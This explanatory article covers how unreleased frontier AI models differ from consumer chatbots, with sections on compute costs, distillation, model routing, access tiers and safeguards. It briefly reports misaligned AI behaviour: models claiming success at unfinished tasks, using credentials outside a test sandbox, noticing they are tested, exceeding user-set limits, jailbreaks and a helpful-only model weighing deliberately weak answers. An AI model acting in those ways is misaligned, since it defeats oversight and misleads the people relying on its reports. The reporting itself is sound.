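# Unreleased frontier AI models: how they differ from consumer chatbots, and why regulators focus on the companies that build them

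## What chatbots, models and frontier developers are

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence model that is among the most capable of its time. The few companies that can train one are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most people encounter their models through the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These companies also have models that the public cannot use. Some are released to the public after weeks or months inside the company, some go only to selected organisations, and some are never released. Governments have begun to write rules for frontier developers, and some of those rules apply before anyone outside the company can try the model.

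### The model and the product

A model is a trained neural network. The developer stores and guards it as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the network turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text as tokens (short words or pieces of words), computes a likely next token, and repeats this until the answer is complete. When the company builds a product, it adds things the weights don't include, such as a web browser, a record of earlier conversations and subscription plans.

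ChatGPT is a single product that runs on several models. OpenAI says that more than 1.2 billion people use it every week. When the GPT-6 generation reached ChatGPT in October 2026, the Free and Go plans ran GPT-6 Luna, the more expensive plans ran GPT-6 Sol, and the "Pro" reasoning option ran GPT-6 Astra, according to OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reported that OpenAI began moving paying users to GPT-6.2 Sol in late November. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same question can therefore get answers from different models.

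The network can also change while the product's name stays the same. On 29 October OpenAI gave its free users a new version of Luna that writes shorter and less flattering answers. Its answers to OpenAI's own health questions were about 12% shorter on average, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), and it made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures.

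Much of what a user experiences as "the AI" is software around the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned at length. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" models took over. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) list similar tools and limits. In August 2026, free users could keep three scheduled tasks running, while Plus and Pro subscribers could have ChatGPT act whenever a new Gmail message arrived, and ChatGPT's browser could work on some websites after the user had signed in.

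Researchers call a model and the components added to it an AI system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts the network's architecture and weights as part of the system, along with the databases the model searches and the prompts that steer it, because these additions strongly affect what the system can do. A safety test of the model alone can therefore miss things it does once it has a browser and a password.

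Other businesses can use OpenAI's models without going through ChatGPT by using an API, which connects one company's software to another's. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) describes how a customer-service department might use it to check a customer's order history, find the probable fault and prepare a remedy. A shop that offers such an assistant has a chatbot, but it did not train the model it rents and cannot change the model's weights.

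### From training to retirement

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, code and images. They have the network repeatedly predict the next token, and adjust its weights after each batch to improve the predictions. The network gains most of its knowledge at this stage, but it does not yet work well as an assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

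Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Developers first train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number based on, for example, whether a program ran or which answer people preferred, and an algorithm shifts the model's weights towards whatever scored well. The model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how attempts are scored. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering. According to Infobae, the company said it had given too much weight to immediate user ratings such as the thumbs-up. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, may also learn to claim success at tasks they never finished, as OpenAI acknowledged when it launched GPT-5. The company tested for this by removing the pictures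 from a set of questions about pictures. The older o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Testing of that kind goes on during training and becomes more formal before release. The developer measures what the model can do, looks for dangerous abilities and often invites outsiders to help. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR tested the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released in June. These figures may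 overstate the improvement, because the new model's output included suspicions of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

By then the company's own staff may already be working with the model. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". External deployment serves the public or private customers. One example of internal deployment from 2025 is "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that only Google's own engineers could use (AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025). Testing and internal use overlap in practice, because tests can involve real work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that "prerelease testing" included software migrations that the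 company's engineers could not otherwise have carried out.

Developers often release models in stages. OpenAI opened a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026, with general availability to follow (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). In September it gave GPT-6 Astra to customers in its Daybreak program before the wider public, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Restricted release was a temporary stage for these models, but it is the intended form of release for others, including Mythos 5.2.

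Companies can retire models quickly. GPT-5.6 leaves ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, 180 days after its preview began. OpenAI told users that it generally retires models two generations back, and that this "frees up compute so more people can use our more capable models", as quoted by TechRadar. Some users objected, including one who said that no newer model came close for cybersecurity research. Retirement ends access to a model but does not oblige the company to delete its weights.

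### Training compute and inference compute

The compute that OpenAI wants to free up is its chips' capacity to do arithmetic. Researchers count that arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model, and several laws use it to define frontier models. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it produces output.

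A rule of thumb connects the two. For a network that uses all its weights on every token, training takes about six operations per weight per token of training data, and running the model takes about two per weight per token of output. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens (round numbers, not those of any real product). Training compute is then

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

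and an answer of 1,000 tokens costs

2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP,

leaving aside the cost of reading the question. Thirty billion such answers use as much arithmetic as the whole of training. That sounds like a lot, but an audience the size of ChatGPT's gets there after 25 answers each.

The developer pays the training cost once and the inference cost with every answer, and it can change how much inference a model does without changing the weights. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the user sees the first word. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a new slider that lets Plus and Pro users choose how much thought goes into each response, and a new "Think" button for free users. Extra inference improves quality. GPT-5 pro was a variant of GPT-5 that thought for longer and ran several lines of reasoning in parallel. In OpenAI's own comparison,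 on more than 1,000 realistic prompts, outside experts preferred its answers to those of the ordinary reasoning version 67.8% of the time.

### Four levels of access

Who can use a model is a separate matter from how the model works. In late November 2026 the levels looked like this:

| Level | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free default model | Anyone, even without an account | GPT-6 Luna |
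| Best paid model | Subscribers and paying developers | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Restricted release | Organisations that the developer approves | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Unreleased model | The developer's staff and invited testers | An unnamed Claude model that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem |

Open-weight models fall outside this scheme, since anyone can download the weights and run them.

GPT-6 Luna is also the reserve model in the Plus and Pro plans, used once subscribers run out of GPT-6 messages. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the company's "new frontier model for your hardest projects", to paying users of ChatGPT Work and the Codex coding tool, and to developers through the API. It is OpenAI's best model on sale, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many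 benchmarks. At each model's highest reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and GPT-6.2 Sol 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable widely with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and provides Mythos, which lacks those safeguards, only to authorised organisations (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026). Anthropic first released a model in two forms like this in June (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If someone asks Fable 5.2 to write a program that exploits a security hole, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. So the second and third levels can differ only in their safeguards.

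Unreleased models are the hardest to describe because the public cannot use them. 1,000 copies of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. An earlier attempt with an unreleased Claude model took 11 days, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. The method may explain part of the gap, but an unreleased model is not necessarily stronger than those on sale. Outsiders also cannot always tell which model produced a result. In November a start-up, Physical Superintelligence, announced a mathematical proof obtained with a "non-public Anthropic model". Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that this was Fable 5.2, which selected partners had been using in preview, as Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reported.

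### Why chatbots and frontier models are not separate things

An unreleased frontier model and the model in a consumer chatbot are often the same network before and after release. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, the models in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months as internal models before release. The essay also contrasts policymakers who debate chatbots with a "real frontier" behind closed doors, which encourages the mistaken impression that chatbots and frontier models are separate technologies.

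Within months of a frontier model's launch, chatbot users can get a model with similar general ability. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first model with what it classes as critical cybersecurity capability. Less than three months later, GPT-6.2 Sol was becoming the everyday chat model for paying users. Sol scores about the same as Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, but the index measures general ability, so this does not show that Sol is as good at breaking into computers. OpenAI rates even its free model, GPT-6 Luna, "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, a level at which it requires extra safeguards.

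The intuition is partly right. Many chatbots run smaller and cheaper models, which developers can make by distillation, training a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. But in that case the same company makes both networks. The four highest scores that Mynavi News lists belong to three developers, each of which runs its own chatbot. These companies decide what to train, who tests it, which of their staff may use it and when, if ever, the public gets a version.

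A reader who knows only the chatbot will want to know how it differs from a model that its maker has not released, why regulators focus on the developer when the chatbot is the part people use, and how anyone can oversee a model that nobody outside the company can see.

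## Why the model in a chatbot is often smaller than the strongest one

OpenAI gives all ChatGPT users GPT-6 Luna but reserves its Astra models for paying users, largely because of cost. The company pays for every answer, and its bill grows with the size of the model and the number of users.

### The cost of answering everyone

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for each token. Nearly all parameters are weights, so the rule of two operations per weight per token becomes 2N operations per token. Here N is the number of active parameters, the ones the network uses for that token. A design called mixture of experts divides much of the network into blocks and sends each token through a few of them. Such a model could hold 2 trillion parameters and use 100 billion for each token.

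Take a hypothetical week in which 1.2 billion people, about as many as use ChatGPT, get 20 answers each, with an average length of 1,000 tokens. Only the size of the audience is a real figure. Together these people receive

1.2 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10³ = 2.4 × 10¹³ tokens.

If the model has 2 trillion active parameters, each token takes 4 × 10¹² operations, and the week comes to

2.4 × 10¹³ × 4 × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP.

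A model with 200 billion active parameters would use a tenth of that, about 10²⁵ FLOP a week. In a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computation AI models take to train, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. The larger of the two hypothetical models would use that much computation every week just to answer questions.

Spread evenly over the week, 10²⁶ operations are about 1.6 × 10²⁰ per second. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second (again a round number), the larger model needs 160,000 chips and the smaller one 16,000. The real need would be higher, because people don't space their questions evenly and chips rarely work at full speed while generating text. Chips that are answering free users' questions can't train the next model at the same time, and training also takes many chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,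 has said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026).

Memory adds to the cost of running a model, on top of the arithmetic. Every parameter, active or not, normally has to sit in fast memory next to the processors. At one byte each, 2 trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes, far more than a single chip holds, so the developer has to split the model across many connected chips. The chips must also read the active parameters again for each new token. One read can serve many users at once, but a bigger model still tends to be slower and more expensive.

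*Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists the prices OpenAI charges outside developers for three models, which give a rough idea of the spread. The last two columns below show what one 1,000-token answer and the hypothetical week would cost at the listed output prices.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One answer | The whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 5 cents | $1.2 billion |
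| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | 1 cent | $240 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.05 cents | $12 million |

These are selling prices, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. But even if its costs were several times lower than the prices in Astra's column, Astra would be too expensive to give away.

A developer has far fewer employees than public users. Suppose 5,000 employees each use 10 million tokens a week, 500 times what each ChatGPT user gets in the example. Together they would still use only about one five-hundredth of the public's total. A company can therefore afford to run a model for its staff that it could not afford to offer to the public, regardless of how safe it thinks the model is.

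### How distillation makes a smaller model

A developer that has trained a large model will want a cheap one that can do most of the same things, and distillation is a common way to get it. Researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student.

The developer first collects many prompts, ideally like those users will send, and runs the teacher on them. It can save the teacher's text. Because it owns the teacher, it can also save the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains more information. For example, given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to everything else. An encyclopedia would supply only the word Canberra, while the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a much more plausible answer than "bread".

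Next the student gets the same prompt and produces its own probabilities. A loss function turns the mismatch into a single number. A common choice is cross-entropy,

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the student begins with 60% for Canberra, 30% for Sydney and 10% for the rest (counted as one token for simplicity), the loss is 0.60. It reaches its minimum, 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The training algorithm nudges the student's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, then moves on to the next token, and does this billions of times.

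Developers often add a second term to the loss that compares the student with known correct answers, which keeps it from copying all of the teacher's mistakes. They may also soften the teacher's probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. With T = 2, the teacher's 90, 8 and 2% become roughly 69, 21 and 10%, and the student learns more from the unlikely options. When only the teacher's text is available, the student trains on that text, which is how one company can distil another's model through an API.

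The student usually keeps the teacher's tone, formats and skill at common tasks, since the prompts are full of them. It has fewer weights in which to store facts, so it tends to lose obscure ones first. It also does worse on long tasks, because small losses of reliability multiply. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 50-step task without an error in 61% of attempts, but at 98% per step it does so in only 36%. Someone who uses both models for recipes and emails may never notice the difference, though it is obvious to someone rebuilding a large program.

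### From the GPT-5 router to a slider

A company with a cheap model and an expensive one must decide which answers each question. The best-documented attempt to automate this choice is the router OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools the answer would need and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct.

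OpenAI's router made free users more expensive to serve, even though it sent easy questions to the cheap model, because hardly any of them had been choosing the expensive model before. Their use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% in four months, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025). On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching from the Free and Go plans and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default, though these users could still pick a reasoning model themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

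Accounts differ on why OpenAI moved free ChatGPT users to a cheaper model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* reports that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because people preferred a quick answer to a better one. Both could be true, since reasoning costs more and takes longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better.

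At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI said it planned to combine quick answers and reasoning in a single model. By the autumn of 2026, it had largely replaced the router with a slider that users set themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from the end of October, describes five positions. GPT-6 Sol handled Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, so moving between those four changed only how long it worked. The fifth, Pro, used GPT-6 Astra. Plus subscribers could choose settings up to High, and Pro subscribers could choose all five. Some automatic switching remains in ChatGPT Business, where an administrator or user can find a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking time even on Instant.

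The "Think" button on the Free and Go plans gives Luna more time rather than switching to a larger model. The help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna, although OpenAI had announced in its release notes that GPT-6 Luna would start reaching these plans on 8 October. Free users got unlimited text chats in August, as Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* described, in exchange for the weaker model. OpenAI can afford this because each answer costs a twentieth of a cent, even at list price.

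OpenAI adjusted the version of GPT-6.2 Sol used in paid chats for everyday conversation, according to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026). In OpenAI's own test of especially difficult requests, the model followed instructions 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. The announcement did not mention the Free and Go plans or bringing GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary chats.

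Usage limits can move even customers who pay $200 a month to a weaker model from the previous generation. When they use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at Medium, according to the October help page.

The Decoder doubts that the slider helps people much. Its article *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* points out that most users ignored the old model menu, and that picking the right model probably mattered more than picking one of five thinking levels.

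### Thinking time as a second dial

An answer takes 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters, so a smaller model can use as much computation as a larger one by writing more tokens. A model with 200 billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, the same as a model with 2 trillion active parameters that answers in 1,000 tokens. Extra reasoning helps most with mathematics, code and other problems that break down into steps. It helps much less when the answer depends on a fact the model never learned.

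Outside developers can also adjust reasoning effort on the strongest models. OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five levels, from low to max, and a limit of 128,000 output tokens per response. At the launch price, a response of that length costs $6.40, compared with 5 cents for one of 1,000 tokens.

A model's published benchmark score may not describe the version that answered a particular ChatGPT user. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports each score as the best at any effort setting, so somebody who uses the same model at a low setting should expect weaker results. OpenAI also warns there that its test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT produces, because the instructions and tools are different. It adds that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats is not quite the same as the one in its coding tool. OpenAI had tuned the chat version for everyday conversation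 and offered it nowhere else.

A strong network remains fairly strong even with little or no written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, describes tests in which Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The tests estimated the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that Astra gets right half the time. The best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because few of the tasks were hard enough for Astra to fail. An earlier forecast, using the same tasks and data up to April 2026, had suggested that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. According to the post, the task set has limits, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that Astra's strength doesn't come only from reasoning at length.

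A more capable model can also need less time. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The price per token fell by only 20%, or 60% for input stored from earlier requests, so much of the saving must come from using fewer tokens or reusing more of them.

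### What "larger" means

When people suspect that AI companies keep a larger model in reserve, "larger" may refer to total parameters, active parameters or the computation used in training. A model that is larger on one of these measures can be smaller on another, and a larger model is not necessarily better.

GPT-5 is the clearest example. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the last. OpenAI had already released GPT-4.5, but replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which Epoch believes was smaller and which did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

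Epoch's explanation depends on how developers divide computation between pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times more computation for pretraining than for post-training. Then researchers found methods for training models to reason, and tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining budget. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that once took $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train would need only $20 million for pretraining and the same $2 million for post-training. The dollar amounts are approximate, and the saving depends on the test used to measure performance.

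OpenAI could presumably have built an even better model by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch, it lacked the time. Reasoning training requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a big network, and getting it right takes experiments and carefully made training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

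Epoch considers lower running costs a possible secondary reason for GPT-5's smaller size, but isn't sure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one. The cost of serving a billion people is a good reason for a company to offer them a small model, but that doesn't show it is why GPT-5 was small.

Epoch's comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It is also unclear how to count distillation, in which a large model generates training data for a small one. Epoch leaves open whether the computation behind the large model should count towards the small one's total, which complicates laws that use training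 compute as a threshold.

The same essay predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training computation than GPT-4.5. Brockman's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra is consistent with that prediction but can't confirm it, because total computation also depends on how long the GPUs ran and how efficiently. If we assume, for illustration, that 100,000 GPUs each did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for 90 days, the run would come to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

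More training does not guarantee a better model either. Epoch gives the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model that used more than three times the training computation of GPT-4. Most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 did not use that much, yet Behemoth still failed to clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks.

OpenAI's current pair of models shows that a cheap model can be nearly as capable as an expensive one. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Sol, released in late September 2026, nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at one-fifth of the price per token. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports OpenAI's results, in which Sol equals Astra on DeepSWE, a programming test, and comes within 2.1 percentage points on OSWorld 2.0 at about one-seventh of the cost per task. Astra still leads on a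 set of scientific tasks, where it costs $23.80 per task and Sol costs $5.47. The two GPT-6.2 models released in November are half a point apart on one coding test, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol outscores the original Astra on an evaluation called LifeVal at about one-seventh of the cost. OpenAI chose and ran many of these comparisons itself, so they probably show Sol at its best. Even so, within eleven weeks the September flagship's advantage over the cheaper line was small or gone on several tests.

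The prices of Astra and Sol don't show that Astra is about five times the size of Sol, because price depends on more than size. OpenAI charges twice as much for a fast mode that runs the same Astra model at double the speed. GPT-6.2 Astra costs a fifth less than its predecessor, which could be due to a smaller network, better software, cheaper chips or a thinner profit margin. Companies also charge more for a product that has no close rival.

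Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders mostly infer size from prices, speed and executives' interviews. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra includes scores from dozens of tests but no parameter count. Engadget called GPT-5.6 Luna the smallest model in its family, but OpenAI's help page describes it as the fastest and cheapest, which suggests that it is the smallest but doesn't confirm it. It is reasonable to infer that Luna is smaller than Astra. Outsiders can only guess how much smaller it is, and whether Sol is a distilled Astra or a separately trained network.

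Companies also sometimes hold back a stronger model for reasons other than cost. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to go with GPT-6.1 Sol, but cancelled Astra's public release after internal tests because it had become better at complex tasks and worse at staying within the limits that users set.

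## How safeguards and permissions differ inside and outside the company

A developer can cancel the release of a risky model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or take the less drastic step of letting different people use the same model under different conditions. Safeguards limit what the model will do and for whom, and permissions determine which files, programs and machines it can use. A model that is fairly harmless in a filtered chat window may be dangerous without the filters, or with a password to the company's servers.

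### Safeguards around a public assistant

Developers usually begin with refusal training, a part of post-training. They give the model harmful requests and reward it for declining them, which builds the tendency to refuse into the weights. Refusal training fails when someone gets the model to comply anyway, which researchers call a jailbreak. It also fails when the model turns down a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI adds other safeguards.

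Filters are separate programs that check what the user sends, what the model writes, or both. Many are themselves AI models, called classifiers. A filter can block a request, stop an answer or pass the conversation to another model, and the developer can improve the filter without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage cyber filter. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It sends anything suspicious to a language model trained for the purpose, which takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block the conversation.

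Even an accurate filter flags many innocent users, because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are malicious, and that a filter catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It would flag about 40,000 harmless conversations, roughly 400 for every malicious one it catches. Many requests are also "dual use". A security engineer and an attacker may ask the same question, and it may be impossible to tell from the text which of them wrote it.

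Account checks use information about the person. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can adjust how readily the model refuses requests. It applies a stricter setting to accounts it considers higher risk, and approved professionals can get a looser one. These checks can fail because a developer may misjudge a customer, and approval is weak evidence of how the customer will behave later.

Rate limits cap how much anyone can use the model in a given period. They make large-scale misuse slower and more expensive, and they give the developer time to notice it. They don't help when a single answer is dangerous.

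Some misuse is only visible across many requests, so developers also review stored conversations, though this may come too late to prevent the first harm. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train on this data and to log every time an employee views it.

These measures mainly target users with bad intentions. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions that no user requested. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and stop what looks unauthorised. ChatGPT or the Codex coding tool may then ask the user to review the action, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warned customers that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

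### Helpful-only versions

Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they design to comply with any request. They need these partly to measure what a model can do. If a public model refuses to help a tester with a weapon, the tester learns about its refusal training but not whether it could have helped. Testers who mistook refusal for inability would underestimate the danger if the safeguards failed.

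Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for red teaming, in which experts act as attackers, and for trials of how much the model could help people plan a chemical or biological attack. It ran its automated tests of advanced biological design on the final model because refusals weren't a problem in those tests.

Developers can also use a helpful-only model to test another model's safeguards. Anthropic built an automated attacker around a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 and had it try to get Fable 5 to complete simple cyber tasks, with up to 400 turns per attempt. A model with normal refusal training would probably refuse some of that work.

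Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a helpful-only version is normally a separate, closely related network rather than the public model with a filter switched off. Anthropic did not directly compare its helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, though it expects their dangerous abilities to be similar. On a small fraction of biology tasks, the helpful-only version still showed signs of considering a refusal or a deliberately weak answer, but Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions.

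Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that frontier companies often use helpful-only models for internal research and development, where an unrestricted model is more valuable. It is unclear how much everyday work is done with these models. The employee coding sessions Anthropic describes used a mixture of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so at least some of its staff work with the same versions as customers.

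### One model, sold as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come closest to a controlled comparison because they differ only in their safeguards. They are the first pair that Anthropic made from a single model, and both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, and lifted the cyber safeguards for them.

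Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers. When one flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the app switches to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The API blocks the request by default, but developers can choose to have another model answer. Anthropic says that more than 95% of early Fable sessions involved no switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos.

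The extra classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and frontier model development. The classifier for frontier model development detects work such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips, because Anthropic worries about speeding up rivals that may lack comparable safeguards. But Anthropic's staff use the model every day for research and engineering.

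Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. The company's classifiers fired so consistently on these tests that it considers Fable 5's cyber performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The right-hand column below is therefore a fair guide to what a Fable user would get.

| Test | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average share of the stages of an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine completed | 78% | 40% |
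| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets in which the model caused at least a memory-safety crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced on the first attempt | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap is small for reproducing a known flaw but very large for turning a crash into a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. So the classifiers matter most in exploit development. The Firefox result should be interpreted with some care, though, because the test left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences that a real attacker would face.

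The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The model took over a weakly defended company network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts. It did not complete its attacks on a similar network with basic defences or on a simulated industrial control system. The institute judged it capable of attacking small, poorly secured company networks once it had access to them. None of the simulations had human defenders. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk but decided it needed the additional safeguards anyway.

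Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

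The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a benign exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist did better than all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was small, and every pair used the model, so the exercise cannot show how the generalists would have done without it.

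In a separate trial, however, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers rarely thought the model's ideas were new, and it sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic also had no laboratory evidence that the model's biological designs would work. It still thinks that without safeguards the model can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

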